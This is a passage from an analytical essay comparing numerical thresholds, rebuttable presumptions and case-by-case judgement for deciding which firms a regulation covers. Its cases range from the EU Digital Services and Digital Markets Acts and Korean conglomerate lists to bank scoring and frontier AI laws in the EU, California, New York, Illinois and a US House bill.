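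More generally, let *d* be the extra share of firms that the threshold misclassifies and *h* the cost of each mistake. The break-even number of firms is 27 / (3 − *dh*). With *d* at 0.1, the rule does not break even for any number of firms if *h* is 30 or more. A mistake about a systemically important bank could easily cost far more than 30 times as much as checking its accounts. In that case the costs of writing and applying the law hardly matter, and the regulator should choose whichever method makes fewer or less harmful mistakes.

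A threshold may classify firms more accurately than officials do if the officials are short of staff or firms mislead them. If investigators misclassify two firms in ten and the threshold misclassifies one in ten, *d* is −0.1. When each mistake costs 10 units, the threshold is cheaper for seven or more firms. With few candidates, the case for a threshold therefore depends mainly on how accurately it classifies firms compared with the officials who would otherwise decide.

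Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out in advance how it applies to them. This is a strong argument against leaving firms to guess whether they are dominant, as European competition law does. It is a weaker argument against designation by judgement, because a regulator can investigate first and impose duties afterwards. For example, AT&T knew it was a dominant carrier, even though the Federal Communications Commission had used judgement to classify it.

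### Counting users in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates search engines and online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks and marketplaces. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU on average. The legislators chose this figure because it was about a tenth of the EU's population, and they linked it to changes in population. The share of the population using a service measures its reach, which matters more than revenue if the worry is the spread of illegal goods or false information.

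The Digital Markets Act uses the same user threshold as the Digital Services Act, but only as part of a presumption. Under the Digital Services Act, a service above the threshold cannot avoid designation by showing that it is harmless. It can only dispute its user count, as some companies have done.

Services must report their user numbers every six months, according to EDAA's *DSA Obligations for Very Large Online Platforms*, a guide from an advertising industry body. The first counts were due on 17 February 2023. The European Commission designated 17 platforms and 2 search engines 67 days later, on 25 April, and gave them four months to comply, according to Reed Smith's *D(SA)-Day for VLOPs and VLOSEs*.

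With a fixed threshold, European officials could make 19 decisions in ten weeks without guessing at each company's effect on competition. Japan's deconcentration commission was just as quick in 1948 without a threshold, but most of its designations led to no action.

Officials could then turn to how the services behaved. The European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated in November 2026, gives the dates for AliExpress, an online marketplace with 104.3 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated it in the first group and asked it for information in November 2023 and January 2024. That March, a little under eleven months after the designation, it opened formal proceedings to examine whether AliExpress was obeying the law. In the Standard Oil case, the courts had to decide in one trial whether the law covered the company and whether the company had broken it.

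WhatsApp took longer to designate, even though millions of Europeans use it. Private messages do not count as content on an online platform, but WhatsApp also has Channels, a feature that lets people broadcast updates to a wide audience. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026), almost seven months after that period ended. The threshold of 45 million users did not settle which users to count, so someone had to decide that Channels users were the right ones.

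Once that kind of question is settled, the threshold can cover services that its drafters did not have in mind. In August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit, the gaming service Roblox and OpenAI's ChatGPT, all based on the user numbers they had reported. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the total at 28 services. To include ChatGPT, the EU had to decide that it was a search engine, but it did not need a new law or a theory of how chatbots resemble social networks.

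### Counting assets in South Korea

South Korea has used a size threshold since the 1980s to restrain its large business groups, many of which belong to a founding family. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) publishes a new list of these groups every year. A group with total assets of at least 5 trillion won, about $3.4 billion, must disclose its ownership and internal dealings. Groups that reach a higher threshold, half a percent of GDP, face tougher limits, including a ban on their companies owning shares in each other.

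According to MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026), the 2026 list has 102 groups, up from 92 a year earlier, and 47 of them face the tougher limits. Eleven groups joined the list and one, Youngone, left because its assets had fallen below 5 trillion won. The Asia Business Daily reported that E-Land had dropped from the upper class to the lower. The KFTC did not have to find that either Youngone or E-Land had become less powerful to make these changes.

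The 102 groups have 3,538 affiliates, according to Lokmat Times, or about 35 each. The KFTC adds together the assets of all the companies under common control. A company belongs to a group if the person who controls the group, together with relatives and associates, is the company's largest shareholder and holds at least 30 percent of its shares, or if they direct its management in practice. Korean officials therefore have to decide who controls each company before they can work out the size of a group, as American officials did under the utility law of 1935.

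The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) first names the group's "same person", the individual or company that controls it. This choice determines which companies count as affiliates and who has to disclose what. The same person is usually the founder or an heir, but the KFTC may name a company as an exception. One condition, according to the Korea Herald's *Coupang secures injunction in FTC ownership dispute*, is that relatives of the individual who ultimately controls the group take no part in managing its Korean affiliates.

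That condition is now the subject of a lawsuit. Coupang, a Korean online retailer whose parent company is listed in the United States, joined the list in 2021 after its assets passed 5 trillion won. For five years the KFTC named the parent company as the same person. In April 2026 it named the founder, Bom Kim, because it found that his younger brother, a vice president, influenced the group's logistics and delivery policies. Financial News' *Coupang and KFTC Clash in Court Over Designating Bom Kim* (2026) explains that Kim would have to disclose every year the stakes that he, his wife and his relatives held in affiliates in Korea and abroad, and could face criminal punishment for withholding the information or giving false answers.

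Coupang objected that there was no risk of profits being moved to Kim's family, because the parent company owned all of the Korean business and neither Kim nor his relatives held shares in the Korean affiliates. It also pointed out that US securities rules already required it to disclose dealings with related parties. The KFTC replied that a foreign-controlled group should be treated the same as a Korean one, and told the court that the law gave it broad discretion to decide who the controlling person was.

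The Seoul High Court suspended Kim's designation on 14 July 2026 because it saw an urgent need to prevent irreparable harm. The suspension lasts until 30 days after the court rules on the lawsuit. Coupang does not have to make the extra disclosures during that time, according to The Korea Times' *Court suspends FTC order naming Coupang founder Bom Kim as controller* (2026). In November, KFTC examiners recommended referring Coupang and Kim to prosecutors for submitting false information about the brother's role, according to SBS's *공정위, '총수 지정자료 허위 제출' 쿠팡·김범석 고발 의견*. The commission had not yet decided.

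Coupang's reported arguments all concern the controlling person and the disclosures that follow from naming him. It has not claimed that its assets are below 5 trillion won. The diplomatic pressure also concerned Kim personally. Daum's *Antitrust regulator designates Bom Kim as Coupang's 'controlling entity' in regulatory reversal* reports that American officials signalled that senior security talks with South Korea would be difficult unless Kim had legal protection. A defender of thresholds can fairly say that the litigation and lobbying concerned the one part of the decision that required judgement. But with only an asset test, the KFTC would have had no way to decide which companies' assets to add up.

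It also relies on the groups for its data. Herald Business' *Fair Trade Commission toughens referral standards for false filings by conglomerates* notes that a company can escape designation by submitting false information. Courts can currently impose at most two years in prison or a fine of 150 million won. The Korea Herald's *FTC to fine conglomerate heads for omitting affiliates from regulatory filings* describes a plan, announced in August 2026, to fine the heads of groups up to 10 percent of the omitted affiliates' combined assets or average annual sales, whichever is larger. If a group left out companies with assets of 500 billion won, the maximum fine would be at least 50 billion won, more than 300 times the current maximum. A threshold is quick to apply only if the regulator can trust the figures or punish firms heavily for falsifying them.

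### The errors that defenders accept

Defenders of a fixed threshold have to concede that it will put some firms on the wrong side. A platform with 44 million users in the EU may spread as much dangerous material as one with 46 million, but only the larger one has the heaviest duties. The first European list included Wikipedia, a non-profit encyclopedia written by volunteers. In 2026 the Korean list added the Korean Teachers' Credit Union, a mutual fund for school employees, though it has no founding family that could use one company to enrich itself at the expense of another.

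Legislators could correct some of these errors without turning to case-by-case judgement. As Kaplow pointed out, a law's complexity is separate from whether officials settle its content before or after firms act. A rule can have several criteria and a list of exceptions. The EU could have exempted non-profit encyclopedias, for example, or set a lower threshold for services used mainly by children. But a more detailed rule takes longer to write. If the extra criteria raised the cost of writing the rule in the earlier example from 30 to 42 units, the rule would need 13 firms instead of nine to break even. Companies could also lobby for each new exception.

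Fixed thresholds will still misclassify some firms, and the argument for accepting these errors is that people can see them. Critics of the European threshold can name a platform just below it and ask legislators to lower the number. Under case-by-case judgement, if an official wrongly decides that a firm is harmless, the reasons may be in a file that nobody outside the agency has read.

How much error is tolerable depends on what designation requires of the firm. If a company only has to report the size of its training runs, designating it unnecessarily creates a few days of paperwork. If designation means splitting up the company, as it did for Dai Nippon Beer, crossing a numerical threshold is a poor reason to do it.

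## The case for combining a threshold with judgement

Under a mixed design, officials use a numerical threshold to settle the easy cases and save their time for investigating the cases in between, where the threshold may have misclassified a firm. A regulator does not need an investigation to learn that a village shop is not dominant in groceries, or that European businesses depend on Google Search.

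The earlier cost example shows when combining the two is worthwhile. Suppose again that the threshold misclassifies two in ten firms, an investigation misclassifies one in ten, and each mistake costs 10 units. With a hundred firms, the authority could apply the threshold to all of them and then investigate 25, which would add 100 units of work.

| Method | Work | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
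| Threshold only | 130 | 200 | 330 |
| Investigate every firm | 403 | 100 | 503 |
| Threshold, then 25 well-chosen investigations | 230 | 75 | 305 |
| Threshold, then 25 random investigations | 230 | 175 | 405 |

If the authority chooses its 25 firms well, they include 15 of the threshold's 20 mistakes, while a random 25 would include about five. The mixture is the cheapest method if the authority chooses well, but it costs more than the threshold alone if the authority chooses at random. An investigation costs 4 units and may go wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the threshold is more likely than not to have misclassified the firm. If each mistake cost 100 units, a chance of misclassification of about one in seven would be enough to justify investigating.

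### A number that opens an inquiry

In 1948 the British Parliament set up a Monopolies Commission, which could examine an industry only if the government referred it. The government could refer the supply of a product if one company, or several under common ownership, supplied at least a third of it. The Fair Trading Act of 1973 lowered the figure to a quarter. A company that reached the threshold had no new duties. Ministers could order changes, such as lower prices, only if the Commission found that the monopoly operated against the public interest.

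A fixed share threshold would have treated Pilkington and Roche alike because their market shares were similar, but the Monopolies Commission reached opposite conclusions about them. Pilkington made nearly all of Britain's flat glass, and the Commission found in 1968 that its monopoly did not operate against the public interest. Roche supplied almost all of two tranquillisers, Librium and Valium, and in 1973 the Commission recommended cutting their prices by 60 and 75 percent.

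Parliament could choose a low figure because crossing it had limited consequences. Three years earlier, Judge Hand had said that 33 percent was certainly not enough for a monopoly, but in Britain a third was enough to start an inquiry. The 1948 Act also covered companies that together supplied a third of a product and behaved in ways that restricted competition, even if they had no agreement to do so. The nine Chicago warehouse firms would easily have met that test.

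A threshold of this kind saves work only on the companies below it. The authority still has to investigate companies above it fully and prove its case before anyone can impose duties. Ministers also chose which industries to refer, so a company could hold half a market for years without anyone examining it. Parliament dropped the share test for such inquiries in 2002, but its 2024 law on large digital firms uses a turnover threshold similarly, to limit which firms the competition authority may consider for "strategic market status".

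### A number that shifts the burden of proof

German law has presumed since 2013 that a company with at least 40 percent of a market is dominant. Before that, the threshold was a third. The law also presumes that three or fewer companies that together have half of a market, or five or fewer that have two-thirds, are jointly dominant unless they can show that they compete strongly with one another or have no commanding lead over the other companies in the market.

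In Germany, a company with a market share of at least 40 percent is presumed dominant, but the presumption decides the case only if the evidence is inconclusive. The Federal Cartel Office, the country's competition authority, still has to investigate the market. If it finds that the rivals of a company with a 42 percent share could double their output within months, it may well conclude that the company is not dominant. If the evidence about rivals is inconclusive, the company is found dominant, whereas a company with a 38 percent share would not be on the same evidence.

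The Office also has to define a market before it can calculate a firm's share, as Judge Hand did for Alcoa. Germany has since added a separate power for large digital firms, section 19a of its competition act, that does not depend on market share.

The European Union avoided having to define markets in the Digital Markets Act by using figures that mostly come from a company's own records. Each part of the definition of a gatekeeper has its own test, and a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper only if it passes all of them.

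| Part of the definition | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
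| Entrenched and durable position | Both user figures met in each of the last three financial years |

The market-value test lets the Commission catch companies that have many users but do not yet earn much from them. According to the Act's recitals, a high valuation reflects a company's potential to make money from its users in the near future and its ability to raise money and buy other companies.

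A company that passes every test must notify the European Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company may send arguments against designation with its notification. The Commission may reject them without further inquiry if they do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If they do, it may open an investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. The recitals exclude disputes over market definition and claims that the company's conduct makes its service more efficient, two kinds of argument that often prolong competition cases. The EU's AI Act also uses a rebuttable presumption, based on training compute.

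For a service below the thresholds, the Commission should try to finish its investigation within twelve months. It may consider facts that the thresholds don't cover, such as how hard it is for customers to leave. If it thinks a company is not yet entrenched but expects it to become so, it may impose only some of the usual duties.

Putting the burden of proof on companies is practical because they hold most of the evidence. If the authority has to prove everything, a company may gain by saying little and letting officials search. Under a presumption, a company that says nothing will be designated, so it has a reason to produce evidence. It will still choose evidence that suits it, but officials will have something to check.

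### Whether the exceptions stay exceptional

The Commission made its first designations under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023, covering 22 services of six companies. It immediately accepted the arguments against designating Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, although all three met the user thresholds. It also opened investigations into Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing search engine and Edge browser, and Microsoft Advertising. In February 2024, it decided not to designate any of these four.

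The number of people who use a service can be a poor guide to how much businesses depend on it. Bing had enough European users to pass the test, but Google handled the great majority of searches, so a business lost far less by not appearing on Bing than by not appearing on Google. People used iMessage mainly to write to friends and family rather than to businesses.

The Commission also used judgement to designate iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had eleven times as many business users as the Act required but slightly too few end users. The Commission found that both groups were locked in, and expected the number of end users to grow. It made the designation in April 2024, under eight months after opening the investigation.

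By October 2024, 33 services had passed the thresholds, and the Commission had accepted the arguments against designating ten of them. That share, 30 percent, is high for a route that the Act reserves for exceptional cases. Exceptions were rarer by company, as only two of the nine companies, Samsung and the social network X, avoided designation altogether. The decision not to designate Bing carried less risk than exempting all of Microsoft would have, because the company still had duties for Windows and LinkedIn.

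By then the Commission had completed five investigations into companies' arguments against the presumption, the four from 2023 and one into X, and all five ended without a designation. In the cost example, an investigation was worthwhile once the chance of a mistake passed one half, so an authority that investigated every such case would sometimes find that the threshold had been right. The Commission never found this in its five investigations, which suggests that it may have been rejecting other arguments that deserved a closer look, although five cases are too few to prove it.

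### The TikTok case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, made this complaint in court. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, ByteDance was the only gatekeeper with EU turnover below €7.5 billion. The presumption applied because investors valued the whole group at more than €75 billion and TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022. ByteDance argued that most of its value came from China, that many TikTok users also used other social networks, and that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram. The Commission rejected these arguments without an investigation.

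ByteDance wanted an investigation whenever a company raised doubts about the presumption. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the EU General Court held that raising doubts was not enough. A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is called into question. The company may use non-numerical evidence if it relates directly to the presumption. The court pointed out that if a company could answer the three-year user test only by citing the number of years it had met the test, no company could ever rebut that presumption.

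The EU General Court also found that the Commission was wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low European turnover as irrelevant on the ground that the company had met the alternative threshold on market value. The court agreed that low turnover could not rebut the presumption on its own, since a company would then in effect have to meet both thresholds to be designated, but held that it could count in combination with other evidence. A company with a high valuation and low European turnover therefore has some chance of avoiding designation, which it would not have if the thresholds were conclusive.

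ByteDance still lost its case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024), the judges thought the group's high value and TikTok's many European users showed that the group could earn much more from those users. TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and young users spent more time on it than on other social networks. It had also kept growing after Meta and Alphabet launched competing short-video services. The judges found that the Commission had made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but that these did not affect the result.

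The finding that TikTok was an important gateway seems easier to defend than the finding that its position was durable. The current version of TikTok had launched in the EU only in 2018. A test of three years above 45 million users measures how long a service has been large, which is only loosely related to whether a rival could replace it. MySpace, for example, led social networking for several years before most of its users moved to Facebook.

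ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. Its lawyers argued that a law meant for entrenched companies was also catching fast-growing challengers, Courthouse News reported. The Commission replied that the law was designed to apply before a platform became untouchable. That aim is reasonable, but it means designating some companies that would have lost their position anyway.

*TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reported ByteDance's claim that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok users also used several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok. Both could be true. If 75 percent of 125 million users were also on other platforms, about 31 million would not be, and a business that wanted to reach them might have to use TikTok.

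In October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an Advocate General who advises the Court, recommended that the judges dismiss the appeal. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports his view that TikTok can be an important gateway even if people also use other networks. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were expected to rule in the following months. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, notes that the opinion covers only part of the appeal. He reads a "high degree of plausibility" as a stricter standard than mere doubt but looser than the near-certainty that the Act's wording seemed to require.

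The standard of proof matters more here than the burden of proof. If a company only had to show that it more likely than not fell outside the definition, the burden would decide few cases other than those where the evidence was evenly balanced, as it does in Germany. Because the Act's standard is higher, a company can have a respectable argument and still not get an investigation.

### Cloud services below the thresholds

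Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure rent computing power and storage to other organisations. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether to designate them as gatekeepers, although neither met the thresholds (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services and had passed the size test as groups, so their cloud services presumably fell short on user counts. Those counts suit an app that people open every day, but a hospital that rents servers may count as one user, however many patients would suffer if the servers stopped.

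The Commission told Amazon and Microsoft in June 2026 that it was inclined to designate them. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) described the findings as preliminary, despite its headline, and reported that the Commission had found AWS and Azure to be the largest and second-largest cloud providers in the EU. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* later reported that a decision was due in November but could slip.

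The twelve-month target passed on 18 November without a decision. At the end of that month, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules* cited two people with direct knowledge as saying the Commission would designate both services within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply, so the duties would apply about eighteen months after the investigations began. For a company above the thresholds, the same process takes a little over eight months if the Commission rejects its arguments at once.

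Microsoft objected that regulators were ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. CNA puts global market shares in early 2026 at 28 percent for AWS, 21 percent for Azure and 14 percent for Google Cloud. It is not obvious why the line should fall between 21 and 14 percent, and the Commission will have to explain its choice because no published figure settles it. A low threshold would have settled all three cases the same way, but legislators would first have had to find a measure that suited cloud services.

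AWS, Azure and iPadOS all belong to companies that the Commission had already designated for other services. These cases therefore give little indication of how well the power would work against a company new to the regime, whose business officials would know less well.

### A score that supervisors may correct

The Basel Committee's method for finding global systemically important banks starts with a score. It has five equally weighted categories:

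- size
- interconnectedness, meaning claims and debts between the bank and other financial institutions
- substitutability, which covers payments, underwriting, trading and the safekeeping of assets
- complexity, which covers derivatives and assets that are hard to value
- activity across borders.

Most categories combine several measures. For each measure, officials divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000. For example, a bank with 1.2 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 120 for size. Suppose the same bank has the other scores in this table.

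| Category | Score | One-fifth of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 120 | 24 |
| Interconnectedness | 150 | 30 |
| Substitutability | 100 | 20 |
| Complexity | 200 | 40 |
| Cross-border activity | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 650 | 130 |

The bank's overall score is 130. The Committee refers to banks that exceed the cut-off, but its lowest band runs from 130 to 229, so this bank would just enter it. It would need extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. If it reduced its complexity score from 200 to 195, its overall score would fall to 129 and it would leave the list. This gives banks a reason to reduce some of these measures at the end of the year, when supervisors record them.

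The cut-off is lower than it may look. In each category, the sample's scores add up to 10,000, so with 75 banks the average is about 133. A few very large banks raise that average, and most of the sample falls below it. The 2024 list had 29 banks.

Because the score is an average, a bank can offset a low score in one category with a high score in another. The bank in the example scores below 130 in three of the five categories but reaches the cut-off because of its complexity. Under the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, a service must pass every test separately, so iPadOS fell outside the presumption despite its huge number of business users. Averaging has the opposite weakness, because an extreme result in one category could by itself put a bank on the list. The Committee prevents this for payments and similar services by capping the substitutability category at 500 points, which add at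 most 100 to the overall score.

A bank has no right to rebut its score. The supervisor in its home country, or another authority, can seek to override the score but must make the case to the rest of the Committee with evidence that others can check. The Committee does not accept the argument that a bank would be easy to wind up, because the score is meant to measure the damage from a failure before taking that into account.

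Overrides seem to be as rare as the Committee intended. When it prepared its first list in 2011, home supervisors used their judgement to add two of the 29 banks. In 2022 the Committee agreed that supervisors could use judgement to move some banks in the European banking union, where a loan from France to Germany is in some respects domestic, to lower bands that require less capital. It said this would not remove any bank from the list.

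The small number of overrides is weak evidence that the score is accurate, because supervisors have little reason to propose them. A supervisor who adds a bank from its own country to the list raises that bank's costs relative to foreign rivals. A supervisor worried about a bank can instead require more capital under national rules, without having to persuade colleagues from other countries.

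## How AI laws and bills decide who is covered

Legislators and officials have used most of these designs for frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have fixed thresholds. The European Union applies a rebuttable presumption to models above a threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. A US executive order lets the head of an intelligence agency decide where to draw the line. Coverage depends on a model's training compute, capabilities or number of users in some laws, and on the revenue or spending of the company behind it in others.

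### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is the company that puts it on the European market. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, audio, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

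Under *Article 51*, published online by the European Commission, a model enters this higher class if it has "high-impact capabilities", as measured by suitable tests and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

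The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is only evidence of it. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP meets the test if it performs as well as the best models, and its provider should notify the Commission. The provider would have to determine this itself by comparing its model with rival models that keep improving, whereas checking whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP only requires adding up the compute used to train it.

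The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or of learning that its model will meet it. Suppose a company starts a 90-day training run that will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for a model it intends to release. The run will pass 10^25 FLOP on day 30, but the company knows this on the first day, so it should probably notify the Commission by day 14.

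The company may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. A company could argue, for example, that it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a method that worked badly, and that the resulting model is far less capable than the leading ones. An argument that it had few customers would probably fail. Unlike the Digital Markets Act, Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond.

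The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* presents this power as a complement to the threshold, for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those above it. It calls for an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII, which has seven. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the first few:

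- the number of parameters, which are the values inside the model that training adjusts
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training required
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images.

The other three criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, are the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users.

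Under the market reach criterion in Annex XIII, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching this number settles that criterion, but the Commission must still weigh the other six before deciding whether the model belongs in the higher class. The same figure has a greater effect in the Digital Markets Act, where it helps to create the presumption that a company is a gatekeeper. Because Annex XIII counts registered users, it may miss businesses that download a free model without registering.

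A provider whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model entered the class through the compute presumption. That provider has to argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and regularly update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline for the first list. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk even if the Commission has not listed it, so a provider cannot rely on its model's absence from the list.

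### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

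The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which improves a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so California's law applies although neither stage would pass the threshold alone. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the original run.

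A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. The law can therefore apply from the start of training, before anyone knows what the model can do. Under this wording, a company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computing power itself.

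A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI, so a supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training its first frontier model.

The law uses compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine how much it requires of them. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in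 a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human oversight.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

California's legislators knew that these thresholds would leave out some developers, and they accepted this to avoid burdening smaller companies. They wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

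New York's original RAISE Act used a different definition. It covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and the legislature had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

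The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the cost test and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. New York's legislators thus addressed one likely case of over-inclusion with an explicit exception, which the European Union did not do for non-profit encyclopedias.

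Under the New York bill, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The office publishes a list of the large developers that have filed. Each company applies the bill's two numerical thresholds to itself, so officials do not have to decide beforehand who belongs on the list. The attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation.

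Illinois uses the same two thresholds as California in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from that date and publish a framework from 2028. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. A company that just passes the $500 million threshold therefore has more obligations in Illinois than in California.

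All three states count the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward the $500 million threshold. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, either directly or through other companies. Unlike the American utility law of 1935, the definitions do not give a percentage of shares that amounts to control. If a company with $200 billion of revenue owns 30 percent of an AI start-up, somebody has to decide whether it controls the start-up before the threshold can be applied. This does not affect the largest AI developers, whose own revenue exceeds the threshold.

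New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. Officials might use this definition to treat several companies that divide a training project among themselves as one developer.

The American compute threshold is ten times the European one, so a model that used 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside all three state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared the state laws, several state bills and the European rules as they stood in June 2026, and concluded that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the states.

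### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill also defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations and includes later training in the count. But it divides frontier developers into three tiers, using AI spending as well as revenue.

A "large frontier developer" must have had both more than $50 million of gross revenue and at least $1 billion of AI-related development spending in the preceding 36 months. A "very large frontier developer" must have had both more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending. The developer counts its affiliates' figures as well as its own and checks the totals on the first day of each month.

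The bill defines the relevant spending as money that a company pays or owes for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether its accounts treat the money as a current expense or an investment. The definition leaves out running finished models for customers, so a company that uses the same data centres for training and for serving customers would have to divide the cost between the two uses.

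The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the duties of each tier. All frontier developers would publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents. Large ones would also publish a framework, register with the Department of Commerce and be audited annually on whether they follow the framework. Very large ones would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which could see their unredacted records at any time and would judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

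The bill also allows case-by-case judgement in emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development or use of a frontier model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power would cover all frontier developers, including those with no revenue, but not a developer whose models had all stayed below 10^26 operations.

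The bill's second tier would not cover the same companies as the state laws. A frontier developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years counts as large in California but would not under the bill. One that earned $60 million in total and spent $1.5 billion would count as large under the bill but not in California. The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers on the same subjects, a provision its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The first company could therefore lose its heavier duties without gaining new ones.

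The period for measuring revenue also matters for a company that grows quickly. Suppose a lab has spent $3 billion on AI and starts to earn $100 million a month in January 2027. If the bill's tests already applied, the lab would count as large on 1 February, because its revenue would have passed $50 million. Under the state laws, its revenue would pass the $500 million threshold in June, but it would not count as large until 1 January 2028, because those laws use revenue from the previous calendar year.

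The bill's definition of an affiliate may contain a mistake. It covers only control "through an intermediary", while the state laws also cover direct control. Read literally, the bill would count a parent company's revenue if the parent owned an AI developer through another company, but not if it owned the developer directly. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this.

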